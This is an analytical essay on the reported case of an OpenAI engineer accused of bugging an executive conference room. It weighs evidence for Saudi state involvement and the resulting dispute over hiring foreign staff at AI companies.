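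AI companies are taking the threat from states seriously. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) wrote in late November that OpenAI had reportedly hired from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, which sells companies intelligence about such threats, said that foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider profits from its customers' fear of spies, so its warnings deserve somewhat less weight. The hiring is better evidence because the companies are spending their own money, but they would have good reason to do it even if Alfozan had no ties to Saudi officials.

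### A colleague's father

Some commentators were more careful than the experts. Leavy wrote on the British site UnHerd the day after the announcement that "nobody knows yet" what Alfozan's motive was. But he also passed on a claim by the investigative journalist Scott Stedman that Alfozan's colleagues at RAED Ventures, the Riyadh investment firm, include the son of a senior Saudi intelligence official.

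Even if Stedman is right, Alfozan's connection to an intelligence service is indirect, running through a colleague and that colleague's father. Evidence that someone had passed a request through these people would be very important. Without it, the connection is weak evidence, because investment firms in Riyadh like to employ well-connected people, many of whom have relatives in government.

Leavy also wrote that Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee. If so, a Saudi official who wanted a compatriot inside the company could only have approached him. But the same is true of anyone in the kingdom who wanted to hire a Saudi engineer from OpenAI, as we know the royal was trying to do.

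### Would anybody do this unpaid?

The Washington Post's anonymous expert did give a reason for suspecting Saudi involvement, saying that nobody does this sort of thing unpaid. Spelled out, the argument is that bugging an executive conference room is too risky to do without pay, so somebody must have been paying Alfozan. On this argument, the payer was almost certainly the Saudi state, because Alfozan is Saudi and has Saudi connections.

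Alfozan stood to lose his salary, his profit-sharing package and his freedom, but it is less clear that he saw the risk that way. If he left a recorder in a bag with his wallet, he may not have expected to get caught, in which case he would have needed less persuading.

The claim that nobody takes such a risk unpaid may mean that nobody does it without hoping to gain something. That is nearly true, but the gain need not come from a customer. In the self-started account, Alfozan could have hoped to time a sale of his shares, start a company, or impress a future employer who didn't know the recordings existed.

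Or it could mean that nobody does it unless someone has paid him or agreed to pay him. That would show there was a customer, but it isn't true. Linwei Ding copied Google's files hoping to make money later from his own start-up. The argument sounds convincing because the first meaning is plausible, but only the second would point to Saudi Arabia.

The FBI evidently doesn't accept the second meaning either. Its investigators were examining whether Alfozan had gathered information for Saudi Arabia without being recruited, so they presumably thought this could happen.

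If somebody did pay Alfozan, the sum was probably large. If he saw a 10 per cent chance of getting caught and losing about $2.5 million in salary and profit-sharing, his expected loss would be $250,000, not counting the risk of prison. That is close to the $300,000 that the crown prince's aide paid Abouammo, who had a less lucrative job to lose. The equipment cost so little that Alfozan didn't need anyone to fund the project. Leavy gives the price of the circuit board as $14.

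Prosecutors have not publicly alleged any payment for the recordings. The family's business-class tickets, which CBS News put at the top of its story on the detention memo, and the consulate's offer of bail money both came after the arrest. Neither could have persuaded Alfozan to plant a recorder in September, unless someone had promised beforehand to look after him and his family if things went wrong. An earlier payment into a Saudi account remains possible.

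If there was a customer, it might just as well have been an investor or a rival company as the Saudi state.

These doubts compound. If there is a 60 per cent chance that Alfozan had a paying customer, and a 60 per cent chance that any such customer was the Saudi state, the chance that the state paid him is 36 per cent. "Almost certainly" means roughly 95 per cent, which would require both figures to be about 97 or 98 per cent. No public evidence comes close to supporting figures that high.

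An expert on the Middle East could reasonably be confident in judging whether a royal is likely to be speaking for the government, as Kristin Diwan did for the jury in the Twitter case. But the argument depends mainly on why employees steal from their companies, and knowing Saudi politics doesn't help much with that. Because the expert is anonymous, readers also cannot check what he or she knows about either subject.

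In fairness to the expert, the royal's messages were not yet public when the Post published its story, three days before prosecutors filed the detention memo. The messages allow a better version of the argument, which is that nobody takes such a risk without expecting a reward, and the royal was offering Alfozan a future in Riyadh. This version doesn't depend on a payment, so the lack of one doesn't weaken it.

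However, it supports at most the account that Alfozan was encouraged, and only if the offer depended on what he brought with him. The royal seems to have wanted him anyway. If Alfozan already had a job offer, he had less reason to commit a crime to get one, though he might still have hoped for a more senior post.

### The dispute over foreign staff

The question of who was behind the recorder soon turned into a dispute about whom AI companies should hire. The investor Shaun Maguire and Palmer Luckey of Anduril argued that technology companies should focus on hiring US citizens. In April, six months before the arrest, Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin,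 Duncan and colleagues, 2026).

Maguire and Luckey's side can fairly say that ties abroad create particular risks. A foreign government may find it easier to approach one of its own citizens, appeal to his patriotism or pressure his relatives. He may also have somewhere to go if he gets caught, as Alzabarah did. These risks exist whether or not Saudi Arabia was behind the recorder.

The case is a poor argument for a citizens-only hiring rule. Such a rule would have kept OpenAI from hiring Alfozan in July 2025, but he had a citizenship interview in November 2026, so he might have qualified within a year and a half, with the same relatives, royal friend and hopes of working in Riyadh. The rule also would not have stopped Twitter from hiring Abouammo, a US citizen.

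The case also offers little support for Mulligan's proposal. A faster route to citizenship would have given Alfozan an American passport sooner, but there is no obvious reason it would have kept him out of the conference room. Her proposal might have the real benefit of making other engineers less likely to leave for a foreign competitor, but we can't judge the size of that benefit from one arrest.

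Her side's best evidence is the industry's record. Dwoskin and colleagues noted that President Trump had given national medals to six technology leaders the week before, and that five of them were immigrants, including Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. But immigrants whose companies failed don't get medals, and few newspapers write about the many foreign engineers who never steal anything, so medals and spy cases show only how much a few immigrants have contributed and how much damage a few might do. Weighing the benefits of hiring immigrants against the risks would require knowing how often foreign and American employees take secrets, and how much the companies would lose by hiring only one group.

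Alfozan's case also shows how hard it would be to identify a risky employee in advance. His career looked excellent, and Stanford University had invited him to speak. His part-time work for a Middle Eastern venture fund might have prompted some questions, but many engineers invest on the side. OpenAI would have had to turn away many good engineers with similar backgrounds to avoid one who might bug a conference room.

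The researchers who spoke to DiMolfetta and Croxton recommended tighter limits on what employees can access. The facts of the case support that recommendation better than they support either side of the hiring dispute, because a lock that checked Alfozan's badge would have kept him out of the executive conference room regardless of his nationality or who he was working for.
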